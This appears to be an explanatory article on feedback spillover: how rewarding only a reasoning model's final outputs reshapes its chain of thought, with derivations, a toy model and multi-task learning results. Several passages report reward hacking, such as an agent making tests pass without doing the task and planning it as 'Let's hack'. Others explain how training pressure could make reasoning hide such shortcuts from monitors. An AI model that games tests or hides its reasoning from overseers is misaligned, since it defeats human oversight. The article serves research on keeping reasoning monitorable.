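# How training on final answers changes a model's chain of thought through shared parameters

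## Reasoning models and the policy of training only on outputs

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it answers. Everything after the CoT, including the final answer and any explanation, is the output. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples of reasoning models. Developers teach these models to reason largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, then a program or a second model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

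Many developers compute that score only from the output, not the chain of thought. They want to read the reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and they worry that a model graded on its reasoning will learn to write whatever reasoning scores well. But the same network produces both the chain of thought and the output, so training on the output also changes the parameters that produce the chain of thought.

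### One network, two texts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens and produces a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

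S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where S_k is the text so far, M is the network and ⊕ means "append". The loop starts from the user's prompt, S_0, and runs until the answer is complete. Nothing in it changes at the point where the reasoning stops and the answer starts. In DeepSeek's models a pair of tags marks the boundary, and the model writes those too.

The network's parameters, or weights, are numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input into probabilities. Training adjusts them using a gradient, a list that shows how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower some quantity, such as the probability of a particular token. A training step moves all the parameters a little in the favorable direction. An ordinary reasoning model has no separate parameters for its reasoning, so a step that makes an answer more likely can also change what the model writes before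 the answer.

Supervised fine-tuning is one of the two main ways developers get gradients. They show the model finished examples and make each token more probable given the tokens before it. This is the same next-token objective as in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to continue text. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter explains that developers normally exclude the prompt from the calculation so that the model learns to write responses and not users' questions. The model learns to imitate any reasoning in the examples, but it has none to imitate if they contain only answers.

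Reinforcement learning needs no finished example, because the model writes its own attempts and a score arrives afterwards. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the full textbook, breaks the basic update, called the policy gradient, into two factors:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇_θ log π_θ(token | text so far)

Here θ stands for the parameters and π_θ for the probability the model gives to the token it chose. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely, and Ψ measures how good the outcome was. A positive Ψ makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Some algorithms train an extra network to estimate a separate Ψ for each token. Lambert notes that algorithms without this network give every token in the attempt the same Ψ. The tokens in the reasoning then get as much credit as those in the answer, even though no grader looked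 at the reasoning.

### One training episode

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero in enough detail to follow an episode from start to finish. The company trained this model from a pretrained base model using only reinforcement learning.

An episode begins with a question, such as a math problem, in a template that tells the assistant to think before answering. The model writes sixteen attempts, each with a chain of thought and an answer, and each up to 32,768 tokens long (65,536 late in training). A rule-based program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs test cases for coding problems. Each attempt receives an accuracy reward and an equally weighted format reward for putting the reasoning inside its tags, but the reasoning is not graded in any other way.

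Each attempt's effect on the update depended on how its reward compared with those of the other fifteen. DeepSeek subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of the sixteen answers are right and all sixteen attempts use the tags properly. The four correct attempts then score about +1.7 and the twelve wrong ones about −0.6. The update makes all the text of the four more likely, including the reasoning, and all the text of the twelve less likely. If one of the four reached the right answer through a silly detour, the +1.7 applies to the detour too. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, capping how far one update could move the model and penalizing drift from a reference copy.

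During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought also changed in ways the reward did not score. They grew much longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became common as the model began to recheck its steps. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which DeepSeek attributes to the base model's multilingual training data.

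The later model, R1, only partly fits the description "training only on outputs." DeepSeek scored only the final summary for helpfulness, with the stated aim of limiting interference with the reasoning, but it scored the whole response, including the chain of thought, for harmlessness. It also added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language, and accepted a slight loss of performance to improve readability. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a change in R1's reasoning came from training on the output or from direct grading of the chain of thought.

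### Why developers want to leave the reasoning alone

An agent's misbehavior is hard to spot from thousands of lines of edited code alone, but its reasoning often reveals it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that learned during training to make software tests pass without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The model often wrote the plan in its chain of thought first, in phrases like "Let's hack". GPT-4o, a weaker model used as a monitor, caught 60% of the cases of two widespread hacks when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. When it also saw the chain of thought, it caught 95%, though its precision fell from 81% to 77%.

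One reason to expect this frankness is that language models learn from human text, so the reasoning that best helps them reach an answer is likely to be in human language too. Reinforcement learning then strengthens that reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from several leading AI companies, adds an argument from architecture. Inside a transformer, information flows from earlier layers to later ones and can return to the earlier layers only through a written token, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only out of habit, which is a weaker basis for trust. Even on hard tasks, the argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and the incriminating part could still be missing.

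These researchers want to protect monitorability, which is how well a reader of the chain of thought can predict properties of the model's behavior. Baker and colleagues found that directly rewarding or penalizing the chain of thought can make it less informative, and Korbak and colleagues repeat this as a warning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore recommends against strong optimization pressure on chains of thought. A company that wants to show users a presentable version of the reasoning can have a separate model summarize it or clean it up.

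A developer that trains only on outputs gives up some benefits of training the chain of thought too. A chain of thought that broke no usage rules could be shown directly to users, and a shorter one would cost less to run. Training against a monitor can also make a model look better behaved. Baker and colleagues call the loss from forgoing these benefits a monitorability tax. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, also warns that technical and commercial pressures could end the opportunity to oversee models by reading their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues do not treat the policy as absolute. They think it plausible, though far from clear, that some supervision of the reasoning would substantially improve a model's alignment, and they would let a developer trade a little monitorability for a large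 gain in alignment.

### Does leaving the reasoning out of the reward leave it unoptimized?

Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to the network's activations. Nobody supervises either one directly, and training shapes both through what they contribute to a well-rewarded answer. The chain of thought can therefore contain things that the reward discourages in the output, such as an intention to cheat. If a company trains its model never to admit in a final answer that it gamed a test, then on this view the chain of thought should still include statements like "Let's hack".

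Training can optimize a chain of thought even without rewarding it directly. In R1-Zero, a reward for correct answers turned short working into long, self-correcting working. That was the purpose of the training, and no one who favors output-only rewards objects to it. The worry is that training on outputs could also change properties of the reasoning that don't make the answer more correct. For example, training the output to be polite or to avoid mentioning a shortcut might make the chain of thought do the same. Feedback spillover is any change in the reasoning caused by a reward or penalty on the output alone. It could occur through the shared weights or because training reinforces whatever reasoning tends to precede well-rewarded outputs.

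Korbak and colleagues suggest that when developers optimize final outputs to look good to a preference model (a model that predicts what people will like), shared weights could carry some of that pressure to the chain of thought. They did not test this. They also list two ways training could affect the chain of thought without shared weights. Human raters who see the chain of thought may be influenced by it when they judge the answer, and a reward model trained on their ratings will pass the preference on even if its own input never includes the reasoning. And when developers use a monitor to find and patch loopholes, the ones it misses remain, which over many training runs could favor reasoning that the monitor does not catch.

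### Reworded, incomplete or idle

Training on outputs may reword a chain of thought, leave something out of it, or make the answer stop depending on it. Finding one of these changes in an experiment does not show that the others occurred. They are easy to confuse because people read the chain of thought and the network also computes with it.

Levy and colleagues base their argument on that double role. They distinguish reasoning text, the words as an English reader understands them, from reasoning tokens, the same words as input to the network's next step. They use the analogy of a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while they solve a problem on a whiteboard, and who can add one word before each reset. The board has to hold whatever the person needs to continue, but they can leave out sums they did in their head and use abbreviations that a visitor wouldn't understand.

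Their other example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A variant could compute two terms at a time and write down only the second. Another could add ten to everything it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract the ten whenever it uses a number. Both variants reach 42, but a reader would miss steps in the first and misunderstand every step in the second. The argument shows that written reasoning can lead to the right answer even when a reader can't follow it correctly. It doesn't show how often this happens in real models, and Levy and colleagues suggest that pretraining on human language may incline models to use words in roughly their ordinary sense.

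Rewording is the mildest of the three outcomes as long as the words keep their ordinary meaning. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) tests this by having another model paraphrase the chain of thought and then measuring how probable the original answer still is. If the probability falls sharply, the answer depended on information in the exact wording beyond its ordinary meaning, as in the version of the Catalan program that adds ten.

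*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures omissions with a score from 0 to 4 called coverage, which rates whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A second score, legibility, rates whether a person can follow the text at all. Five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and at least 95% for coverage. Those figures come only from hard benchmark problems that the models solved correctly, where they probably had to write the reasoning down. Full coverage also does not show that the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation inside the network. For example, a complete proof could omit the hint that led the model to its answer. The paper deliberately sets faithfulness aside because nobody can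 yet measure it directly.

Whether the answer depends on the chain of thought takes an intervention to find out. Liu and colleagues tell the model to answer without thinking and compare the probability of its original answer with the chain of thought, p₁, and without it, p₀:

Necessity = (log p₁ − log p₀) / −(log p₁ + log p₀)

If the answer has probability 0.9 with the reasoning and 0.1 without it, necessity is about 0.91. If it has probability 0.9 either way, necessity is zero and the reasoning had no effect on the answer's probability, at least for that question. A companion test substitutes reasoning of equal length from an unrelated task, to check whether the model needs only the extra tokens for computation and not their content. Liu and colleagues checked their tests on models they trained to have known faults. One group of models learned to write out a full derivation for questions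 whose prompt already contained the answer. They also point out that unnecessary reasoning might arise without anyone intending it, because training rewards a correct answer whether or not it depends on the reasoning.

Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer can still be useful to a monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) note in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that a chain of thought can carry information about the output even when it is an after-the-fact explanation or merely quotes the answer. But reasoning can also be easy to read and nearly useless to a monitor. When the researchers trained a small model on coding problems and rewarded it only for passing the visible tests, its final chains of thought scored a perfect 4.0 for legibility but 0.81 for coverage, so a developer who checked only legibility would have missed the problem.

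## Deriving how an output reward reaches the reasoning

A reward on the output can change the chain of thought in two ways, and a little algebra separates them. Write x for the prompt, c for the chain of thought and o for the output. The model writes c first and then writes o with both x and c in view, so the probability of the whole response is a product:

p(c, o | x) = p(c | x) · p(o | x, c)

Suppose the reward R depends only on the output. Training raises E[R(o)], the average reward over the responses that the model samples. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the policy gradient becomes

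∇E[R(o)] = E[ R(o) · ( ∇log p(c | x) + ∇log p(o | x, c) ) ]

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, write the gradient of ordinary answer-checking reinforcement learning with the reward multiplying two terms, a reasoning term, ∇log p(c | x), and an output term, ∇log p(o | x, c). The reward therefore affects the reasoning term even though the grader never read the reasoning.

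### Conditional spillover

Many different outputs could follow the same chain of thought. Averaging over them turns the reasoning part of the gradient into

E[ r(c) · ∇log p(c | x) ]

where r(c) is the average reward of the outputs that the model writes after c. This is exactly the gradient that a developer would get by grading the chain of thought directly and giving it the score r(c). Conditional spillover is the change in the reasoning that comes from this term: training reinforces chains of thought that tend to lead to well-rewarded outputs.

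That is often the purpose of the training. If a math problem has one correct answer and the reward is 1 for giving it, r(c) is the probability that the model answers correctly after writing c. Zhou and colleagues therefore sample only the reasoning, append the known answer, and use the model's probability of that answer as the reward. The gradient is the same on average as with an answer checker, but it is less noisy because it doesn't depend on which answer the model happened to sample.

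Output penalties affect the reasoning in the same way. Suppose a developer subtracts 1 from the reward whenever the output mentions a shortcut that the model took, and the output mentions it 95% of the time after reasoning that mentions it and 45% of the time after reasoning that doesn't. Then r(c) is −0.95 for reasoning that mentions the shortcut and −0.45 for reasoning that leaves it out. If the two are otherwise alike, this has the same effect on the reasoning as a direct penalty of 0.5 for mentioning the shortcut in the chain of thought. Penalizing only the output therefore puts half as much pressure on the reasoning as a direct penalty of 1 would.

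If the output mentioned the shortcut equally often either way, the reasoning term would average to zero. This is because ∇log p(c | x) averages to zero over many samples, and multiplying it by the same reward for every chain of thought doesn't change that. The same averaging limits how much training reinforces the silly detour that scored +1.7 in the R1-Zero example. Over enough attempts, the detour also precedes wrong answers, and the negative scores cancel the positive ones. They don't cancel if the detour affects the answer or tends to appear alongside reasoning that does.

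Levy and colleagues describe reasoning tokens under answer-only training as free of specific constraints, as long as they serve the final prediction. This is right when the reward checks only correctness. If the reward also penalizes something in the output, serving the output includes making the penalized text less likely, so the reasoning is more constrained.

None of this requires shared weights. If one model wrote the reasoning and another wrote the output (the two-model split), r(c) would still depend on what the second model did with the reasoning. The effect depends instead on the order of writing. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) splits the gradient in the same way for supervised training of models that make decisions from images. The gradient for the decision depends on the reasoning when the reasoning comes first, but not when the decision comes first. In reinforcement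 learning, putting the output first would end conditional spillover, since later text can't affect a reward that the output has already fixed. But the reasoning could then no longer help the model reach its answer.

### Parametric spillover

The output term, R(o) · ∇log p(o | x, c), holds the sampled reasoning fixed and measures how each weight affects the probability of the output that followed. It changes the reasoning only because the same weights generate both the reasoning and the output. This change is called parametric spillover.

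Token masking, which leaves the reasoning tokens out of the loss, removes the reasoning term but not the output term, so it does not prevent parametric spillover.

The output term can also change how much the answer depends on the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues compare their method with two earlier ones, JLB and LaTRO, which train the model toward the reference answer with full weight however bad the sampled reasoning was. In their example, the reasoning ends with a total of 7 apples, but the correct answer is 6. The earlier methods would still train the model to write "6", which teaches it to contradict its own reasoning. Zhou and colleagues multiply the output term by the probability of the right answer given the reasoning, so a flawed chain of thought contributes little. They suggest this as a possible reason their method performs better, but did not isolate its effect. Answer-checking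 reinforcement learning has a similar safeguard, because it reinforces "6" after the flawed reasoning only when the model actually samples that answer.

The output loss also reaches the reasoning through attention. At each position, a transformer computes vectors called keys and values, and while the model writes its output, it reads the ones from the reasoning positions. Training can therefore improve the output by changing how the network processes the reasoning text.

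Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, isolate this path with a thought experiment. Pretend that position i has its own copy of the weights, θᵢ, and let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j. The gradient of the total loss is then

Σᵢ Σ_{j≥i} ∇_{θᵢ} ℓⱼ

with all the copies set equal again at the end. The terms with j > i adjust the computation at an earlier position to help a later one. If i is in the reasoning and j is in the output, such a term trains the network to prepare material for the answer while it is still reasoning. That can alter the reasoning text, because, as *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, the same hidden state both predicts the next token and supplies the keys and values that later positions read.

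Wu and colleagues removed these terms by blocking gradients at the keys and values of earlier positions, which they call myopic training. On an artificial task that rewarded early preparation, ordinary transformers reached a normalized loss below 0.1. Myopic ones scored between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the loss of a model that always answers zero. On ordinary text, the difference was small for GPT-2-sized models but noticeable in larger ones, such as the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. These experiments used next-token prediction, not reinforcement learning, but they suggest that the attention path becomes more important with scale.

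Blocking this path leaves the terms with i = j, which at output positions still update the same weights that produce the reasoning. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) separates the effect of the path, which it calls pre-caching, from the effect of shared weights, which it calls circuit sharing. To remove both, its method blocks gradients through attention and uses different parameters for the text before and after a chosen position. The parameters for the earlier text then don't depend on the later text. This holds when the training text is fixed, but in reinforcement learning the model generates the text, so the reward would still reach the earlier parameters through the reasoning term.

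### How far one step moves the reasoning

The size of parametric spillover depends on how much the output's gradient overlaps with the reasoning's. Take one sampled response and let A be its advantage, meaning how much better its reward was than the average for comparable attempts. With step size η, the output term changes the parameters by

d = ηA · ∇log p(o | x, c)

Now pick any chain of thought c′ that the model might write for the same prompt. For a small step, its log-probability changes by the inner product of d with its own gradient:

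Δlog p(c′ | x) ≈ ηA · ⟨∇log p(c′ | x), ∇log p(o | x, c)⟩

An inner product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. If it is positive here, penalizing the output also makes c′ less likely. If it is zero, the penalty doesn't affect c′, to a first approximation, and if it is negative, the penalty makes c′ more likely. To predict whether a model will stop mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning, one would compare the inner product for reasoning that mentions the shortcut with the one for similar reasoning that doesn't.

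The inner product is an entry of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a table of how strongly training on one example changes the prediction on another. The formula applies to training in general. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) applies the kernel to fine-tuning pretrained models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses a version of the formula to estimate how training on one prompt changes the response to another. It does this only for the first token of a response, because later tokens also depend on earlier response tokens, which complicates the calculation.

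*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives the reinforcement learning version for every token and splits the kernel into two components. A language model's last layer multiplies a feature vector, which summarizes the text so far, by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The representation component is the inner product of the feature vectors at two positions and accounts for changes to this matrix. The gradient component accounts for changes to all earlier layers.

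The representation component is enough to carry a word-level penalty from the output to the reasoning. Suppose training makes the token y more likely at one position, where the model gave probability p_v to each token v. At another position, where the probabilities were p′_v, this component changes log p′_y in proportion to

⟨φ, φ′⟩ · [ (1 − p_y)(1 − p′_y) + Σ_{v≠y} p_v p′_v ]

where φ and φ′ are the two feature vectors. The bracket is never negative. So whenever the feature vectors point in broadly the same direction, reinforcing a word in one place reinforces it in the other, and penalizing it in one place suppresses it in the other.

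Tomihari found that feature vectors usually point in broadly the same direction. The average cosine similarity between vectors from different samples (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular) was 0.606 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 in Qwen2.5-3B. The Qwen figures varied widely, with a minimum of 0.042. If the same holds between reasoning and output positions, which he did not test separately, then penalizing the word "shortcut" in answers would make it rarer in the reasoning too. This component would mostly shift probability toward other words the model might have used, which could include synonyms. Suppressing the idea itself would have to involve the earlier layers or conditional spillover.

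*ExPO* (2025), a paper on choosing training samples for hard problems, gives a reason to expect weaker coupling. It argues that gradient inner products between different samples contribute little unless the questions and their chains of thought are very similar. This argument rests partly on a simplified model in which different responses have orthogonal gradients at the level of the logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities. Applying that assumption to reasoning and output would rule out coupling between them from the start. Reasoning and output also answer the same question and often repeat the same words, so by *ExPO*'s criterion they are among the pairs more likely to overlap.

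### Adding up the total drift

The kernel formula gives the change for one chain of thought at a time. A standard measure of how much an update changes the whole distribution over chains of thought is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution before the update, p, and the distribution after it, p_new. It is the average of log p(c | x) − log p_new(c | x) over chains of thought c sampled from the old model, and it is zero if the distribution has not changed.

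Expanding it in powers of the parameter step d makes the first-order part vanish, because ∇log p(c | x) averages to zero. What remains is

drift ≈ ½ dᵀF d

Here F is the Fisher matrix of the reasoning tokens, the average of ∇log p(c | x) ∇log p(c | x)ᵀ over sampled chains of thought. F has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is too big to store for a large model, but we can compute dᵀFd without it, as the average of (d · ∇log p(c | x))². The drift is half the mean squared change in log p(c | x) that the one-step formula predicts.

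Because the changes are squared, increases and decreases both add to the drift. An update could make half of the chains of thought a little more likely and the other half a little less likely, for an average change of about zero, and still produce considerable drift. The estimate also doesn't show what changed, since the same number could come from new punctuation or from the disappearance of every mention of cheating.

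Drift adds up over the length of the text. A change of 0.0001 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms) comes to 0.02 nats over a 200-token answer and about 3.3 nats over a chain of thought of 32,768 tokens, R1-Zero's initial limit. With 3.3 nats of drift, someone who knew both models' probabilities could usually tell which one had written a given chain of thought, even if no single sentence looked different.

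### A toy model with one shared parameter

A model with three parameters shows how sharing turns a penalty on the output into a change in the reasoning. Suppose a model may mention a certain fact in its reasoning, in its output, or in both. The logit for a mention, which is the logarithm of its odds, is

- a + ks in the reasoning
- b + ks in the output

Training can adjust the parameters a, b and s. Only the reasoning uses a, only the output uses b, and both use s. The constant k sets how heavily the reasoning and the output rely on s. Whether the output mentions the fact does not depend on what the reasoning contains, so there is no conditional spillover.

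Both probabilities start at 0.9, which is a logit of about 2.2. The developer then penalizes mentions in the output until their probability is 0.1, a logit of about −2.2, so the output logit has to fall by 4.4. Its gradient with respect to (a, b, s) is (0, 1, k), so for every unit that b falls, s falls by k. This lowers the output logit by 1 + k² and the reasoning logit by k². The reasoning logit therefore falls k²/(1 + k²) times as far as the output logit, even though the developer didn't penalize the reasoning.

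| k | Shared fraction | Probability of a mention in the reasoning, plain gradient steps | The same with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

The shared fraction is also the cosine similarity between the gradients of the two logits, (1, 0, k) and (0, 1, k). In this toy model, measuring that cosine before training would be enough to predict exactly how far the reasoning would move.

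The toy model can also test the approximations above. At k = 1, the shared parameter s falls by about 2.2. Applied to this whole change, the one-step formula predicts that the reasoning probability will fall to 0.72, but it falls to 0.50. The Fisher estimate of the drift is 0.22 nats, but the true value is 0.37. Both formulas assume small steps, and both underestimate the effect of this large change.

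The last column of the table shows how much the optimizer matters. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. In the toy model, this makes b and s move by equal amounts whatever k is, so the shared fraction becomes k/(1 + k). Spillover gets worse at k = 0.5 and milder at k = 2. The plain inner product and cosine between gradients leave out this rescaling, so they can mispredict the effect of a training run. Malladi and colleagues extend the kernel analysis to cover Adam.

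The toy model also uses the same k for the reasoning and the answer, whereas a real transformer can compute different things before and after the marker that ends the reasoning. Suppose the reasoning relied on s with its own coefficient m. The fraction would then be mk/(1 + k²). With k = 1 and m = 0.2, the reasoning probability would fall only to 0.85, and with a negative m it would rise. A model that has learned to treat its reasoning and its answers as different kinds of text should therefore show less parametric spillover than one that treats them as a single response.

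The toy model also simplifies by keeping the gradient's direction fixed, so the answer is the same after one step or ten thousand. In a real network, the gradients change as the weights do. Malladi and colleagues studied fine-tuning on 14 language tasks and found that a fixed kernel could often describe it when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word, which is close to what the model had done in pretraining. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that fine-tuning does not automatically stay in the range where such an approximation works, though a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model can keep it there. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, and extrapolating that far from the kernel at the start would be little more than a guess.

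The toy model also omits any effect of the reasoning on task performance. If the model had to state the fact in its reasoning to solve the task, the task reward would push a up while the penalty pushed s and b down. Since a affects only the reasoning, training could in time restore the mention there and still keep it out of the output. The task reward would not restore the mention if the model could use the fact without writing it down, as may often be the case with the fact that it is cheating.

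### What researchers have measured

Based on the toy model, the cosine between the reasoning gradient and the output gradient seems the obvious thing to measure. Calculating full gradients takes a lot of compute because each piece of text needs its own backward pass, so recent work uses only the last layer.

For a single token, the gradient of the last layer's matrix is the product of two vectors: the prediction error δ, which is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the token that appeared, and the feature vector h. The inner product of two such gradients then splits into

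(δ₁ · δ₂) × (h₁ · h₂)

Two tokens have strongly overlapping gradients only if the model makes similar errors on them and represents their contexts similarly. Both factors come from an ordinary forward pass. *ResRL* (2026) uses this identity to estimate how much training on wrong answers interferes with training on right ones.

*Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares whole responses by passing each token's error back through the last matrix and averaging the results into one vector per response. With 8 responses to each of 30 competition math problems, the average cosine between responses from a conventionally trained model was 0.208, and 5.91% of pairs had a negative cosine. The paper's training method, which favors responses with unusual gradients, lowered the average to 0.064 and raised the share of negative pairs to 28.09%. These cosines are a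 proxy for those between full gradients, which could be quite different because each token's error passes through different activations on its way back to the earlier layers.

*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar last-layer calculation to compare a model's correct solutions with an expert's. The calculation adds less than 9% to training time. On six problems with clearly different solution methods, the cosine averaged 0.45 when the model used the expert's method and 0.13 when it used another. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the measure can detect something about the reasoning beyond whether the answer is right.

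All three papers compare one response with another, or tokens from different responses. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) have come closest to comparing parts of the same response, in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*. They studied models that alternate between reasoning and calls to a tool such as a search engine. For each question they sampled 16 attempts and computed gradients over all the model's parameters, with one backward pass for the reasoning tokens and another for the tool calls. Gradients of the same type from different attempts were well aligned, but the reasoning and tool-call gradients from the same attempt were nearly orthogonal. The pattern held at other points in training and in the other models and tasks they tried.

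Li and colleagues interpret near-orthogonal gradients as competition, because a combined update has to compromise between two directions. But the one-step formula implies that when gradients are orthogonal, a small step for one text doesn't affect the other. Gradient conflict in the strict sense, which methods such as PCGrad remove, requires a negative inner product. Li and colleagues did find that training both abilities in the same parameters gave worse results than keeping them separate, so near-orthogonality at individual steps evidently doesn't rule out interference over a whole run.

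Their result is weak evidence about spillover from final outputs, because a search query is short and formulaic, while an explanation to a user often repeats the reasoning in similar words. Their rule for sorting tokens also counts everything outside a tool call as reasoning, so the comparison groups any final answer with the reasoning. "Nearly orthogonal" still allows some spillover. An angle of 87 degrees has a cosine of 0.05, which in the toy model would lower the reasoning probability from 0.90 to 0.88. An angle of 78 degrees has a cosine of about 0.2, which would lower it to 0.79.

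Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for reasoning tokens and final-output tokens, though it would require few changes to existing methods. Zheng and colleagues can already restrict their calculation to the marked reasoning in a response, so someone could also run it on the output and compare the two. An average over thousands of tokens might still miss the effect that matters for monitoring, since two long texts can have almost unrelated gradients overall even if the gradients of the few tokens that mention a shortcut overlap strongly. A better test would compute the update from penalized outputs alone, then take its inner product with the gradients of two chains of thought that differ only in whether they mention the shortcut.

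## What multi-task learning research found about shared parameters

Multi-task learning means training one neural network to do several tasks at once. Researchers in this field study how an update for one task affects the others, which is also the central question in parametric spillover. Their results are relevant to a reasoning model if we treat writing the chain of thought and writing the output as two tasks that use the same weights.

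### Shared trunks and task-specific heads

A typical multi-task network has a trunk, which turns the input into a vector of features, and a small head for each task, which turns those features into an answer. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, write the network for task i as

f_i(x) = h_i(g(x))

where g is the trunk and h_i is the head. CelebA, a common test for these methods, has 200,000 photos of celebrities and 40 tasks, one for each attribute that a photo may show, such as glasses. Every task's gradient changes the trunk, but only the glasses task changes the glasses head.

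In the toy model with one shared parameter, s was the trunk and a and b were the heads. An ordinary reasoning model has no task-specific heads. It is more like the networks that Kurin and colleagues trained to control a simulated robot arm, in which every task uses all the parameters. The input to such a network has to indicate which task to perform. In a reasoning model, the marker that ends the chain of thought does this.

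Sharing parameters across tasks can improve performance, which researchers call positive transfer, or worsen it, which they call negative transfer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, cite an early network that got better at recognizing doors when it also learned to recognize doorknobs. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, found negative transfer when they trained simulated robot arms on ten manipulation tasks. Separate agents eventually learned all ten, but a single agent trained on all the tasks in the ordinary way learned fewer than half.

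### When one task's gradient hurts another

Yu and colleagues attribute much of this negative transfer to gradient conflict. Two tasks' gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, which means that a small gradient step for one task makes the other worse.

Conflict does no harm by itself. The sum of the gradients is still the direction that lowers the total loss fastest, even if the tasks partly cancel each other out. According to Yu and colleagues, the trouble starts when two other conditions hold as well. One is that the gradients have very different lengths, so the longer one dominates the sum. They measure this with

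Φ = 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²)

which is 1 for gradients of equal length and approaches 0 as the lengths diverge. The other condition is high curvature, meaning that the loss bends upward sharply along the step. A gradient describes the slope only at the starting point, so in a sharply curved region it overstates how much the dominant task will gain and understates how much the other task will lose.

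Yu and colleagues describe this as a steep, narrow valley. The optimizer has to move along the valley floor, but one task's gradient points across the valley and is so large that the other task's gradient, which points along the floor, barely affects the update. In their two-dimensional example, Adam reached the valley and then stalled.

### PCGrad, step by step

Their remedy, PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", works like this:

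1. Compute a separate gradient for each task.
2. Take one task's gradient, gᵢ, and compare it with the gradients of the other tasks in random order. Whenever gᵢ · gⱼ is negative, replace gᵢ with gᵢ − (gᵢ · gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ.
3. Do the same for every task, add up the results and give the sum to the optimizer in place of the ordinary gradient.

The formula in step 2 removes the part of gᵢ that points against gⱼ and keeps the part at right angles to it.

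Suppose a model has two parameters, and g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.5, 1) are the directions that improve its two tasks fastest. Their inner product is −0.5, so they conflict. The squared length of g₂ is 1.25, and −0.5 / 1.25 = −0.4, so g₁ becomes

(1, 0) + 0.4 · (−0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4)

The new vector's inner product with g₂ is zero, so to a first approximation, following it no longer hurts task 2. The same calculation turns g₂ into (0, 1), and the two adjusted gradients add up to (0.8, 1.4). If g₂ had been (0.5, 1), the inner product would have been +0.5 and PCGrad would have left g₁ unchanged.

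The table compares PCGrad with simply adding the gradients. A task's gain is the inner product of the update with that task's gradient, so a negative gain means that a small step worsens performance on the task.

| g₂ (with g₁ = (1, 0)) | Plain sum | Gains for tasks 1 and 2 | PCGrad | Gains for tasks 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 and 0.75 | (0.8, 1.4) | 0.8 and 1 |
| (−2, 4) | (−1, 4) | −1 and 18 | (0.8, 4.4) | 0.8 and 16 |
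| (0.5, 1) | (1.5, 1) | 1.5 and 1.75 | (1.5, 1) | 1.5 and 1.75 |

In the first row, the gradients conflict, but the plain sum still improves both tasks. In the second row, the angle is the same but g₂ is four times as long, so the plain sum makes task 1 worse. PCGrad prevents this, but it improves task 2 slightly less than the plain sum does.

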